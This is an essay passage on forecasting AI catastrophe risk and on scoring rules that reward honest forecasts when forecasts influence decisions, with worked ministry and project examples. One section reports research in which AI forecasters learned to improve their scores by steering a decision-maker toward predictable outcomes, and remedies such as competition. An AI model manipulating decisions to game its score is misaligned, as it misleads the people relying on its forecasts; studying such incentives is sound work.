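
Nobody has a comparable theory for AI. Some researchers estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming it would need about as much as the human brain uses. Both the assumption and the estimates for the brain are shaky, and even with a correct answer, we wouldn't know whether people would lose control of the AI.

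Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving Tetlock in which AI systems forecast losses of many sizes, from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. We can observe the smaller losses, and they might tell us something about the larger ones if both have similar causes. Small asteroids are informative about large ones because the same physics applies to both, but a costly AI-assisted fraud and an AI system that escapes human control may have very different causes.

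### No track record

Without similar cases or a theory, forecasters have to rely on judgement, and their judgements differ widely. In the persuasion tournament, the middle half of the AI specialists' estimates of extinction risk ran from 0.25% to 12%, while three-quarters of the superforecasters said 1% or less. Rare events provide very few past results for judging which forecasters to trust.

Suppose the ministry could watch a hazard year after year under unchanged conditions, and wanted to know whether the annual risk was 1% or 3%. It wants no more than a 5% chance of rejecting 1% if 1% is right, and an 80% chance of rejecting it if the risk is really 3%. For a one-sided test, the normal approximation gives the number of years as

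n = [(1.645√(0.01 × 0.99) + 0.842√(0.03 × 0.97)) ÷ (0.03 − 0.01)]² ≈ 236,

or about 240 independent years. Over that time, the ministry would expect 2.4 disasters if the risk were 1% and 7.2 if it were 3%. An exact calculation gives a somewhat longer period, because the approximation is rough when disasters are so few.

The difference between an annual risk of 1% and one of 3% is important because, over 30 years, the first adds up to a 26% chance of at least one disaster and the second to 60%. Finding out from experience which figure is right would take 240 years, which is too long to wait. AI also changes too quickly for one year to count as a repeat of another, and if the disaster were human extinction, nobody would survive to record it.

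Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about comparing forecasters. Suppose forecaster F always states the true probability, and forecaster G does the same except that G never goes below 1%, even for one-in-a-million risks. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and F and G forecast different events. They calculate that we would need around a hundred million forecasts from each to be 95% sure that F would get the better logarithmic score, and around a trillion from each with the Brier score.

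These figures make the problem look harder than it is, because most of the noise comes from giving F and G different questions. If both answer the same questions, as people in a tournament do, their scores differ only when the true probability is below 1%, and roughly 100,000 questions are enough under either rule. But about 1,000 of those would have to involve events with less than a 1% chance, and the persuasion tournament had only 38 resolved questions of any kind by 2025.

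### Why short-run skill may not carry over

The best evidence for superforecasters' skill comes from tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) reports that the organisers chose questions that would have answers soon and that experts thought had between a 10% and a 90% chance of a "yes". On more than 400 such questions, the superforecasting programme's Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of its competitors.

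Tetlock and colleagues concede that their methods will probably help less as events become rarer, and may eventually not help at all. Nobody had tested whether their selection and training produced teams that could handle extreme risks. Forecasters soon learn which of their habits work when they predict next month's events, but they get no such feedback when they predict extinction. The two tasks may also need different knowledge. Someone can be good at extending the trend in AI test scores without knowing how governments, or the AI systems themselves, would behave in a crisis.

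Forecasting skill sometimes does not transfer even within a single subject. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* evaluated about 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases, made one to four weeks ahead. Forecasters generally did worst when cases were changing quickly. Their 95% ranges contained the true figure less than half the time while three of the waves were growing. An AI catastrophe would be a much sharper break with the past than a new wave of a familiar disease.

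Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high, because people who believe AI is extremely powerful are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about it are more likely to take up forecasting. This is reasonable, but nobody knows how large the effect is. They also worry that scoring rules encourage people who are unsure to report the average of their range, which a few high values can pull up. For the ministry's purposes this is not a bias, because expected loss depends on the average. If a risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%, that average is 5.05%.

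### The exchange over Covid-19 forecasts

People who distrust forecasts can still disagree about whether policymakers should use them. In June 2020, two forecasting researchers invited the epidemiologist John Ioannidis and the risk analyst Nassim Taleb to publish their views on Covid-19 forecasting at the same time and then answer each other. The organisers' summary, *Learning from the positions of Nassim N. Taleb and John P. Ioannidis* (2020), reports that both men think forecasting failed, but that Ioannidis thinks policymakers need better forecasts, while Taleb thinks they should not base decisions on such forecasts at all.

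Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020), in *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, collected examples like these:

| Forecast | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital beds needed in New York | up to 140,000 | 18,569 patients in hospital on 10 April |
| Deaths in the month after Georgia reopened | over 23,000 | 896 |
| US deaths per day on 1 June | about 3,000 | 731 |
| British deaths from swine flu in 2009 | 3,100–65,000 | 457 |

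Ioannidis and his co-authors blame poor early data, unrealistic assumptions and groupthink, among other things, for the failure of Covid-19 forecasts. Their examples include an estimate Ioannidis endorsed in April 2020 that the disease would kill fewer than 40,000 Americans that season. By late June it had killed more than 116,000.

Some of the paper's comparisons are unfair. New York had shut down by April, so its low number of patients doesn't show how many beds it would have needed without the shutdown. The Georgia forecast is a better test, because Georgia did reopen. The paper also lists an expert's June warning that US deaths would pass 200,000 in September and notes that daily deaths had since fallen, but the total did pass 200,000 on 22 September.

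Still, later research supports the general complaint. *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* found that about two-thirds of the models did no better than assuming that case numbers would stay the same.

Ioannidis and colleagues want better data and models that estimate the whole range of outcomes, including the harm that precautions do. New York, for example, expected to run out of hospital beds, so it sent Covid-19 patients to nursing homes, where many of the most vulnerable people lived.

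Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, think a single number would have been the wrong thing to forecast even if it had turned out to be right. Their reason is that a few extreme epidemics cause most of the deaths. Statisticians say that such losses have fat tails, and often describe the chance of a loss larger than x as

P(X > x) = (L/x)^α

for large x, where L sets the scale and α determines how fast the chance falls. If α is 1, losses ten times as large are a tenth as likely. Each tenfold step up in size then adds the same amount to the average loss, so the average never settles on a finite value. If α is below 1, each step adds more than the last.

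Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, studied 72 epidemics and estimated that the tail index α of their death tolls was below 1. This means we can learn very little from the average of past epidemics about how bad the next one could be. Cirillo and Taleb don't conclude that the risk is infinite, and it can't be, because the number of people is limited.

Taleb and colleagues therefore recommend acting early against any danger that can multiply, for example by quarantining travellers at the start of an epidemic. They say that people who doubt a pilot's skill should likewise get off the plane before takeoff.

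Ioannidis and colleagues reply that getting off a plane is harder once it is in the air. They add that there is no single worst case to prepare for, only less and less likely ones, so a government must still decide whether to prepare for an event with a 0.1% chance or a 0.001% chance, and how much to sacrifice to do so. They compare a long lockdown to fire insurance that costs more than the house.

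They also object that the 72 epidemics are the famous ones, and that thousands of others may have killed more than 1,000 people without entering the record. Taleb and colleagues answer that they study extremes on purpose, and that random selections of 30 of the epidemics give similar values of α. This is a good defence of their estimate of the tail, which depends mostly on the largest epidemics. But a government can't use that estimate to work out how likely a newly detected outbreak is to become one of them, because that probability depends on how many small outbreaks went unrecorded.

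In *The Probability Conflation*, Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) later applied the argument to forecasting tournaments. They point out that people can be good at estimating the chance of passing a threshold and still know little about the expected loss beyond it. Suppose two forecasters agree that there is a 1% chance of an epidemic that kills more than a million people, but one thinks the tail exponent α is 2 and the other thinks it is 1.1. When α is above 1, the average toll of the epidemics that pass the threshold is α/(α − 1) times the threshold. That average is two million deaths for the first forecaster and 11 million for the second, so their expected losses are 20,000 and 110,000 deaths. Scoring the 1% forecast can't show which of them is right about α.

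This is a serious problem for forecasts of AI disasters that kill at least a given number of people. It matters less for forecasts of extinction, where the number of deaths among people now alive is fixed.

Doubting the probabilities isn't enough to decide whether to restrict AI, because Taleb's argument leads to nearly the opposite policy from Narayanan and Kapoor's. He thinks greater uncertainty about a catastrophe strengthens the case for precautions, while they think restrictions on AI need better evidence than anyone has.

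### Which side of the threshold

Defenders of probabilities reply that decisions rarely need precise estimates. With a threshold of 12%, the ministry should buy its safeguard whether the default risk is 20% or 60%. Taleb and colleagues ask what difference it would make to refine the estimate of a conflict from 15% to 17%. The ministry's decision would be the same at either figure, but it would change if the estimate rose from 10% to 17%, crossing the threshold.

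The ministry also can't avoid the question by refusing to name a number. If it compares expected costs, declining the safeguard amounts to treating the risk as below 12%. Tetlock and colleagues make the same point about precaution. Anyone can invent a worst case for a new technology, and a government that doesn't ban everything must think some of these cases too improbable to act on.

They add that more accurate forecasters can catch the same share of threats with fewer false alarms. In their illustration, forecasters about as skilled as superforecasters could catch half of the real threats while raising a false alarm in 16% of the harmless cases, whereas ordinary forecasters would do so in 31%. But those rates assume the kind of short-run questions that superforecasters are known to be good at.

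Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that declining to restrict people isn't a bet on a low risk, because governments need a special justification for taking away freedom. The ministry could count the loss of freedom as a cost. If it added 10 units to the price of the safeguard, the threshold would rise from 12% to 24%. In *AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can put a number on this cost. But even if we treat protecting freedom as a rule instead, most people would allow exceptions when a catastrophe was likely enough, so we would still need some idea of how likely it was.

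How much the uncertainty matters depends on the cost of the safeguard. The next table varies that cost, keeping the ministry's possible loss at 100 units and the safeguard's reduction in risk at five-sixths. The three estimates are the tournament's two medians for extinction by 2100 and Amodei's 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports.

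| Cost of safeguard | Threshold | Superforecasters (0.38%) | AI specialists (3%) | Amodei (25%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.12% | Buy | Buy | Buy |
| 1 | 1.2% | Don't buy | Buy | Buy |
| 10 | 12% | Don't buy | Don't buy | Buy |
| 50 | 60% | Don't buy | Don't buy | Don't buy |

The estimates are for different events, and the forecasters didn't assume that nobody would take new precautions, so the table is only an illustration. But it shows that people who disagree by a factor of 60 can still agree about very cheap and very expensive measures.

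The estimates don't show whether the risk exceeds the ministry's threshold of 12%. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% could mean a risk above or below that, and so could the 10%–20% that Axios attributes to Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks. Harford notes that Hinton has also said nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

If the ministry gives equal weight to 3% and 25%, the average is 14% and it should buy the safeguard. It should not buy if it gives the 25% estimate less than about 41% of the weight. Buying when the risk is 3% wastes 7.5 units on average, and not buying when it is 25% loses 10.8. The sceptics are right that the ministry cannot determine which weights to use from any track record.

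Very large stakes cause a similar problem. The mathematician Timothy Gowers recently joined the advisory panel of an institute that hopes to use mathematics to make AI safer. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) calculates that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives on average. He also says he is far too uncertain to persuade anyone of a particular view of the risk.

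If the true reduction were a thousand times smaller, it would save about 8,000 lives, and nobody can measure the difference between the two reductions. Either figure might justify paying for some mathematics, but 8,000 lives would be a weak reason to stop AI development worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor compare arguments that rely on small probabilities of enormous losses to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal happiness is reason enough to believe in God.

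### What sceptics would use instead

Harford suggests that describing possible futures may be more useful than estimating their probabilities. He retells a story from the scenario planner Kees van der Heijden about a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. Even a perfectly accurate forecast could have left the company unaware that much of the demand would be for laptops and game consoles.

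In *AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong. They emphasise resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage from shocks that nobody predicted. Their examples include early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) also argues that resilience should be a core part of national AI strategy.

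Robust decision-making, developed by researchers at the RAND Corporation, is a more formal version of this idea. Analysts test each policy in a large number of possible futures, find out where it fails badly, and look for changes that would make it fail less. They prefer a policy that does acceptably in most futures to one that is best in the most likely future. One common measure is regret, which means how much worse a policy does than the best one available in the same future.

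The ministry can use this method without deciding how likely each level of default risk is. Suppose, as before, that inspections cost 4 units and halve the risk, and the safeguard costs 10 units and removes five-sixths of the risk.

| Response | Regret if default risk is 2% | Regret if 30% | Regret if 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 15 | 40 |
| Inspections | 3 | 4 | 14 |
| Safeguard | 8.3 | 0 | 0 |

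If the ministry considers only risk estimates of 2% and 30%, inspections have the smallest maximum regret, at 4 units, and look like a good compromise between people who expect a low risk and people who expect a high risk. If it also considers 60%, the maximum regret from inspections rises to 14 units and the safeguard becomes the better choice. The ministry therefore has to make a judgement about probability when it decides whether 60% is plausible enough to include.

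The final choice also implies a range of probabilities, because inspections have the lowest expected cost only if the average default risk is between 8% and 18%. Robust decision-making thus leaves some probabilities implicit, but it requires much less precision and can draw attention to a compromise that people arguing over one number would miss.

Some policies can be justified without estimating AI risk. If better disease surveillance is worth its cost because of natural epidemics alone, a government doesn't need to know how likely an AI-assisted epidemic is. Narayanan and Kapoor put most of their proposals in this "no regret" category.

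But they also recommend cautiously promoting competition and the open release of AI models, which they admit could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. This makes sense only if they think such an AI is sufficiently unlikely, or far enough away for governments to change course in time. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, although, as a reader of their essay objected, that claim is uncertain too.

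Even policies that nobody would regret compete for money and staff. A government that can afford disease surveillance or an early warning system for AI, but not both, has to compare how much harm each would prevent, which requires at least a rough idea of the probabilities.

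## Rewarding honest forecasts that change their own outcomes

A probability, even a rough one, helps a government only if the forecaster reports it honestly. When nobody acts on a forecast, forecasters can expect their best Brier score by reporting what they believe. But a forecaster who gives a probability for each possible response can sometimes get a better score by lying, because the government sees the result of only the response it chooses.

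### A lie that improves the score

Boeken and colleagues adapt an example that the computer scientists Othman and Sandholm published in 2010. An official can fund one of two projects. The better one has a 50% chance of success and the worse one 25%, but only the forecaster knows these odds. The official will fund whichever project gets the higher forecast.

If the forecaster honestly announces 50% and 25%, the official funds the better project. Its success is a coin toss, so the expected Brier score is 0.25. If the forecaster instead announces 20% for the better project and 25% for the worse one, the official funds the worse one. The forecast for that project is correct, and its expected score is

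0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² ≈ 0.19.

The lie reduces the forecaster's penalty by a quarter and halves the chance of success. The official can't catch it, because nobody finds out how the better project would have done. The logarithmic score also rewards the lie. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) gives the same example with that score, and the lie reduces the expected penalty from 0.69 to 0.56.

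The forecaster gains because the worse project is more predictable. Boeken and colleagues describe a traffic forecaster who finds one road hard to predict. The forecaster can announce a terrible jam there to send every driver to a more predictable road, forecast that road correctly, and never be penalized for the false alarm.

The same incentive can distort warnings in either direction. Suppose the ministry's safeguard cost 30 units, more than the 25 it saves on average. If the forecaster honestly announced a risk of 30% without the safeguard and 5% with it, the ministry would decline to buy it, and the forecaster would expect a Brier score of 0.21. The forecaster could persuade the ministry to buy the safeguard by announcing a 40% risk without it, and would then expect a better score of 0.05, because a 5% risk is easier to predict than a 30% one.

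Now suppose the safeguard costs 10 units again, but the risk is 95% without it and 50% with it. The ministry should buy it. But the forecaster's expected score is better with a 95% risk than with a 50% risk, and it can talk the ministry out of buying by claiming that the safeguard would only reduce the risk to 90%. This improves the forecaster's expected score from 0.25 to 0.05 and raises the ministry's expected cost from 60 units to 95.

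### Why a different formula doesn't help

Boeken and colleagues prove that this problem affects every ordinary score under which a slightly wrong forecast of an easy event can beat a perfect forecast of a hard one. An ordinary score depends only on the forecast for the chosen response and on what then happened. The Brier score, where lower is better, meets the condition. Someone who says 20% about an event with a 10% chance expects a score of 0.10, while someone who correctly says 50% about a coin toss expects 0.25.

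For any such score, there is some way of reacting to forecasts that lets the forecaster score better by lying. For example, a decision-maker might choose the hard-to-predict response when the forecast is accurate and the easy one when it is somewhat wrong. The forecaster then does best by being somewhat wrong. *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction* (Boeken, 2026) gives an example with two projects, where a lower score is better. Announcing the correct forecasts of 50% and 25% leads to the better project and a score of 0.25. Announcing 40% for both leads to the worse project and a score of 0.21, although the forecaster has lied about both the chosen project and the rejected one.

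The theorem applies even if the forecast affects the outcome only through the response to it, the condition that guarantees a correct conditional forecast exists. So forecasters may have no reason to give the correct forecast even when there is one. For any ordinary score, some of the ways people might react would give forecasters a reason to lie, though not necessarily all of them.

Othman and Sandholm had already proved a related result about a decision-maker who always takes the option that looks best. If a score treats good and bad outcomes alike, it cannot reliably lead such a person to the best option and also produce an honest forecast for it. Their proof assumes that there is a single forecaster and that the decision-maker never chooses at random, and researchers have looked for remedies by dropping one or another of these assumptions.

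Hudson studies the problem because developers may train AI systems to make predictions. A system that searches for the forecast with the best expected score could learn to push people towards predictable outcomes, even if nobody intended it to. Hudson gives the extreme example that a dead person is much more predictable than a living one.

### Choosing partly at random

*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) studies decision markets, an idea proposed by the economist Robin Hanson. Experts forecast the result of each option, and the organiser uses the final forecasts to choose one. Experts earn money by improving on the previous forecast, but the organiser cancels all payments for the options not chosen.

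Suppose a manager wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The market gives the first a 60% chance and the second 80%. An expert thinks the true figures are 70% and 80%, so the expert can earn money only by correcting the first developer's figure, and only if the manager hires that developer. The expert can therefore profit by claiming that the second developer is incompetent and pushing the second developer's figure below 70%, so that the manager hires the first developer, who is the worse candidate.

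Chen and colleagues' remedy is to give every option some chance of selection and divide each score by the probability of choosing that option. If the manager picks an option with probability d and multiplies its score by 1/d, its expected contribution is

d × (score ÷ d) = score.

The probabilities cancel, so the expert can't gain by changing which option the manager favours.

In the two-project example, suppose the official funds the project with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time. An honest forecaster expects a penalty of 0.25 + 0.19 = 0.44, the sum of the scores for the two projects. A forecaster who announces 20% for the better project expects a penalty of 0.53, because the official will still sometimes fund that project, and the error will then count ten times.

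The drawback is that the official knowingly funds the worse project one time in ten, which reduces the overall chance of success from 50% to 47.5%. Funding the worse project less often makes this reduction smaller but requires larger payments, because the score for an option picked only one time in 1,000 has to be multiplied by 1,000. Chen and colleagues prove that no decision market can strictly reward honesty about every option unless every option has some chance of being picked, and that the organiser's worst possible loss grows without limit as the smallest of these chances approaches zero.

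In theory, the ministry could get honest forecasts by randomly leaving out the safeguard 1% of the time, which would raise its expected loss only from 15 to 15.15 units. But a minister would then sometimes have to leave the country with a preventable 30% risk of disaster because of a random draw. Hudson doubts that people can commit to taking sufficiently bad actions at random.

Random choice is much more practical when the decisions are small and numerous. For example, a school district with too few tutors could assign some of the places by lottery and then compare how pupils do with and without help. Kim and Perdomo use data from randomized decisions to train a single model that people with different aims can use. A school could use it to forecast graduation accurately or to find the help that would get the most pupils to graduate.

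Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, avoid the lottery by scoring forecasts against a proxy, something observable related to each option's result. The organiser can observe the proxies for all the options and then choose the best option. For example, the ministry might ask forecasters to predict how the safeguard would perform in a laboratory test. The forecasters would have a reason to be honest about the test, but the ministry would still have to judge what the test implies about a real disaster.

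### Giving the forecaster a share of the result

Another approach is to make the forecaster's reward depend on how good the outcome is. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a firm that asks an expert which strategy to adopt. If the expert owns a fixed share of the firm, the best strategy for the firm is also best for the expert. In the two-project example, a forecaster who earns one unit for a success can expect to earn 0.5 units by telling the truth and 0.25 by steering the official to the worse project.

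Like a score based on a single cost–loss ratio, a fixed share rewards good advice but not accurate probabilities, so announcing 90% for the better project would pay exactly as much. To find out what the forecaster really believes, the official can sell shares at different prices. Suppose each full share pays one unit if the project succeeds, and the official offers a total of one share in tiny pieces, at prices that rise evenly from 0 to 1 unit per share. A forecaster who thinks the chance of success is q and buys every piece priced below p expects a profit of

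pq − p²/2.

This is highest when p = q, so the forecaster buys up to the honest probability. The profit is then q²/2, which is 0.125 for the better project and 0.031 for the worse one. The forecaster therefore wants the official to choose the better project and wants to reveal that project's true chance.

This payment equals half a unit for a success, minus half the Brier score whatever the outcome. The half unit is just large enough to stop the forecaster from preferring a predictable failure.

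Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that schemes like this can strictly reward honesty only about which action is best and what value to expect from it. If the official also rewards accuracy about other details, such as how much the results might vary, the forecaster again has a reason to recommend predictable actions. In a version of their example, the best action leads to one of ten equally likely outcomes, and another action is certain to lead to one bad outcome. Under a quadratic accuracy score where higher is better, a forecaster who predicts outcomes honestly would get 0.1 for recommending the best action and 1 for recommending the bad one.

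Boeken and colleagues show that a small accuracy bonus is safe if the decision-maker knows that the options differ in value by at least a certain amount. The forecaster receives the decision-maker's result plus a bonus too small to outweigh that difference. Recommending the best action therefore still earns the most, and among the forecasts that lead to that action, the honest one earns the largest bonus.

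The ministry example shows why the bonus has to be small. If the safeguard costs 26 units, the expected total cost is 31 with it and 30 without it. The forecaster bears the ministry's costs and also loses a set number of units for each point of Brier score. At ten units a point, an honest forecaster loses 30 + 2.1 = 32.1 units on average, while one who raises a false alarm loses only 31 + 0.5 = 31.5, so the forecaster will exaggerate. At five units a point, the losses are about 31.1 and 31.2, so honesty is slightly better. A ministry that doesn't know how close its options are in expected cost can't tell which bonus is safe.

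The main difficulty with paying by results is agreeing on what counts as a good result. Hudson argues that decision-makers often can't specify their values, and that an outcome could change those values or prevent people from reporting honestly how satisfied they are. A defender can answer that the ministry can decide how much to pay after it sees the result, so it doesn't need to write down its values in advance. This helps with ordinary projects, but less with a disaster that might remove the people who would pay.

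Oesterheld and Conitzer find that when several experts give advice, nobody should be able to bet against the project, because an expert who profits from failure has a reason to give bad advice. Experts may also have a stake in the decision. An engineer who makes the safeguard benefits when the ministry buys it, whatever the risk. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, designs scoring rules that compensate for such interests. If the engineer would gain three units from the purchase, the ministry could deduct three units from the engineer's fee when it buys. To do this, the ministry needs a good estimate of the engineer's gain.

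*Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) proposes scoring an adviser's recommendation by how well the recommended action would have turned out, whether or not the decision-maker followed it. This would work for the riverside town but not for the ministry, because the ministry's safeguard changes whether there is a disaster to observe.

### Measuring the error over many cases

Forecasters steer people towards predictable outcomes because the expected Brier score includes both the forecaster's error and the event's own uncertainty, which is p(1 − p) if the true chance is p. If an evaluator could remove that uncertainty from the score, an honest forecaster would have an expected score of zero after either project and would gain nothing by steering.

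The evaluator doesn't know p but can estimate it from repeated cases. Suppose the official funds the same kind of project n times, and a fraction m succeeds. Boeken and colleagues estimate the error of a forecast f as

(m − f)² − m(1 − m)/(n − 1).

The subtraction corrects for luck, because m would differ from p in a small sample even if the forecast were perfect. If 12 of 20 projects succeed, a forecast of 50% has an estimated error of −0.003 and a forecast of 20% has one of 0.147. A slightly negative result just means the forecast was closer to the observed frequency than expected by chance.

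The method needs at least two cases of each response that people might choose. More cases make the score less noisy, but two are enough for honesty to have the best expected score. The evaluator still learns nothing about a response that nobody chose. A forecaster who falsely gives the better project a 20% chance of success, and correctly gives the worse one 25%, has an expected error of zero, the same as an honest forecaster. So the method removes the reward for that lie but doesn't penalize it.

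### Setting forecasters against each other

Hudson proposes hiring two or more forecasters and paying each one for being more accurate than the others. With two, each forecaster's score is their accuracy minus the rival's. If one of them steers the official towards a more predictable project, both find it easier to forecast, so neither gains a higher score.

The official also needs a rule for when the forecasters disagree. The simplest is to believe the more favourable forecast for each project and fund the project that looks best. Suppose one forecaster honestly forecasts 50% for the better project and the other announces 20%. The official believes the 50% and funds that project. The liar's expected Brier score is then 0.34, which is 0.09 worse than the honest forecaster's 0.25.

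If both announce 20% for the better project, the official funds the worse one and the forecasters tie. But either could announce 50%, get the better project funded and win by 0.09, so the joint lie isn't stable. A forecaster who oversells the worse project by announcing 60% gets it funded but loses to an honest rival by 0.12. Hudson proves that in every stable outcome the official picks the best option and gets an honest forecast for it. Among scores that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of competition achieves that.

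The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, which no real forecaster does. Hudson also tested the idea on small AI models in an artificial environment with eight possible actions and eight outcomes. Models trained in the ordinary way became good at predicting the chosen action, partly by influencing the choice. Their forecasts for the full set of actions got worse, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. When models competed, both accuracy and the decision-maker's results kept improving, even when the competing forecasts came from slightly different versions of the same model. Competition also removed much of the tendency to influence the choice from models that had already learned it. The results are encouraging, but the forecasters in the experiment had no private information and no stake in the decision.

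Believing the more favourable forecast could be dangerous for the ministry. Suppose one forecaster puts the default risk at 30% and the other sincerely puts it at 2%. Under the rule, the ministry would believe the 2% and decline the safeguard, so a single complacent expert could leave it unprotected. Hudson shows that averaging the forecasts also works with two forecasters, provided the decision-maker's preferences meet a standard consistency condition. If both experts think the safeguard removes five-sixths of the risk, the average risk is 16% without it and about 3% with it, so the ministry buys the safeguard.

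But then nobody learns which expert was right about the default risk. Another of Hudson's rules strictly rewards honesty about every option by choosing an option on which the forecasters disagree. Hudson notes that even small errors would then make the decision close to random.

### Dangers that come only once

A safety measure against an AI catastrophe may involve a single decision, so there are no repeated cases for estimating a forecaster's error. Random choice works in principle for a single decision, because the incentive depends on expected scores, but few governments would accept choosing at random whether to protect people. Giving the forecaster a share in the result also works for a single decision, if people can agree on what the outcomes are worth.

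Competition is the most promising of these remedies for a one-off AI disaster that most people would survive. It needs no lottery, no repeated cases and no agreed value for the losses, but the rewards have to be large. If the ministry buys the safeguard and the true risk is 5%, an honest forecaster beats a rival who says 2% by only 0.0009 points of Brier score on average. The prize would have to be about 1,100 units of money per point to make that advantage worth one unit. Forecasters who work for AI companies or safety organisations may easily gain more than one unit from influencing the decision.

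None of the schemes that pay after the outcome works for human extinction. A forecaster can be paid only if people survive, and in that case the Brier score is the square of the announced probability, so announcing 0% gets the best score. Competition doesn't help, because whoever gives the lowest figure wins. An organiser can still reward honesty about earlier events that AI forecasters expect to observe, such as the results of a safety test, but the long-range forecast of extinction would remain unscored.

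### When good results reward exaggeration

People who judge a forecaster by the results of the decision have a different problem. In the version of the ministry example where the chance of buying the safeguard equals the announced figure, the expected cost after announcing p is

15p + 30(1 − p) = 30 − 15p.

Announcing the true default risk of 30% gives an expected cost of 25.5, and announcing 100% gives 15. Each ten-percentage-point increase in the announced risk saves the ministry 1.5 units on average.

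Exaggeration helps here only because the safeguard is worth buying. The next table adds a case in which the true default risk is 2%. The safeguard still removes five-sixths of that risk, but it is not worth its cost.

| Announced figure | Expected cost if default risk is 30% | Expected cost if default risk is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | 2 |
| The true default risk | 25.5 | 2.2 |
| 100% | 15 | 10.3 |

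A forecaster whose pay depends only on the ministry's costs will therefore announce 100% in one case and 0% in the other, rather than the probability they believe. The ministers think they are hearing an estimate, but the forecaster has in effect made the decision for them. Kim and Perdomo note that a score which rewards only good outcomes is calculated from the outcome alone, so it doesn't measure the prediction's accuracy.

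One reply is that exaggeration works only until people notice. Suppose a forecaster says 100% when the honest forecast is 30%, and the ministry believes it. The ministry saves 10.5 units on average compared with hearing the honest forecast, but then it discovers the exaggeration and ignores that forecaster's warnings from then on. Each time it does nothing about another 30% risk, its expected loss is 30 units, instead of the 25.5 it would have been if the ministry had believed an honest warning. Over three such occasions, the extra expected loss is 13.5 units, more than the 10.5 it saved.

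This is a good argument against exaggerating dangers that recur. It is weaker for a danger that comes once, because there may be no later warning to protect. It also assumes that people can recognise an exaggeration, and a quiet year after the ministry buys the safeguard would do little to help them.

### What false alarms do to trust

Tornado warnings offer some evidence about what happens when people hear many warnings that come to nothing. The US National Weather Service counts a tornado warning as a false alarm if no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force. *False alarms and close calls* reports that 76% of the service's tornado warnings in 2003 were false alarms by that definition, but argues that such figures misstate the true number. If a tornado misses the warned area by a mile, the warning still counts as a false alarm, though people there may be glad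 they took shelter.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, tested whether tornadoes kill and injure more people where false alarms are more common. They analysed American tornado casualties from 1986 to 2004, using a regression to adjust for other differences between places. A one-standard-deviation increase in the share of an area's warnings that were false alarms raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%. They also estimated that the national decline in false alarms over the period had reduced deaths by 4% to 11%.

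These are large effects, but Simmons and Sutter had no data on whether anyone ignored a warning. They inferred from the casualties that people had. Areas with many false alarms may also differ from other areas in ways the regression didn't capture.

In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) surveyed households within a month of severe weather about what they had done after a tornado warning. A county's actual share of false alarms helped predict whether people had protected themselves, which supports Simmons and Sutter. But it didn't predict how often people thought false alarms happened. This is puzzling if false alarms affect behavior by teaching people to distrust warnings, since people would presumably have to notice the false alarms first.

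Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such effect on behaviour in the southeastern United States. Neither a county's actual share of false alarms nor its number of warnings predicted whether people would take protective action. Residents overestimated the warnings' accuracy, and those who thought false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to protect themselves. Trainor and colleagues cite earlier studies of hurricanes and floods that also found little sign of complacency.

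An experiment shows cause and effect more clearly, though with much lower stakes. Participants used forecasts of freezing weather to make decisions that affected their virtual earnings. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports that false alarms made participants trust the warnings less and earn less. However, the researchers called false alarms only a "subtle" contributor to people ignoring warnings.

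So false alarms may weaken people's response to warnings, but the evidence doesn't show that they destroy trust. Many people still take shelter even though about three-quarters of tornado warnings are false. None of these studies tested deliberate exaggeration, which people may forgive much less readily than the many false alarms an honestly uncertain forecaster will raise.

The number of false alarms is also a poor way to detect exaggeration. The ministry's threshold for acting is a 12% risk. If it faced many separate dangers with a 13% risk each, it would be right to act on all of them, even though about 87% would not have happened anyway. A public that expected most warnings to come true would wrongly conclude that the forecaster was exaggerating.

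### Separating the estimate from the threshold

Exaggerating helped in the ministry example because a cabinet that heard 30% usually voted against a safeguard it should have bought. Improving how the cabinet decides is a better remedy than announcing 100%. Suppose the ministers agree beforehand to buy the safeguard if the default risk is above 12%. An honest 30% then leads to an expected cost of 15 units, the same as announcing 100%, so the forecaster has no good reason to exaggerate. If the true risk is 2%, the honest forecast leads them to decline the safeguard, at an expected cost of 2 units instead of the 10.3 expected if they bought it.

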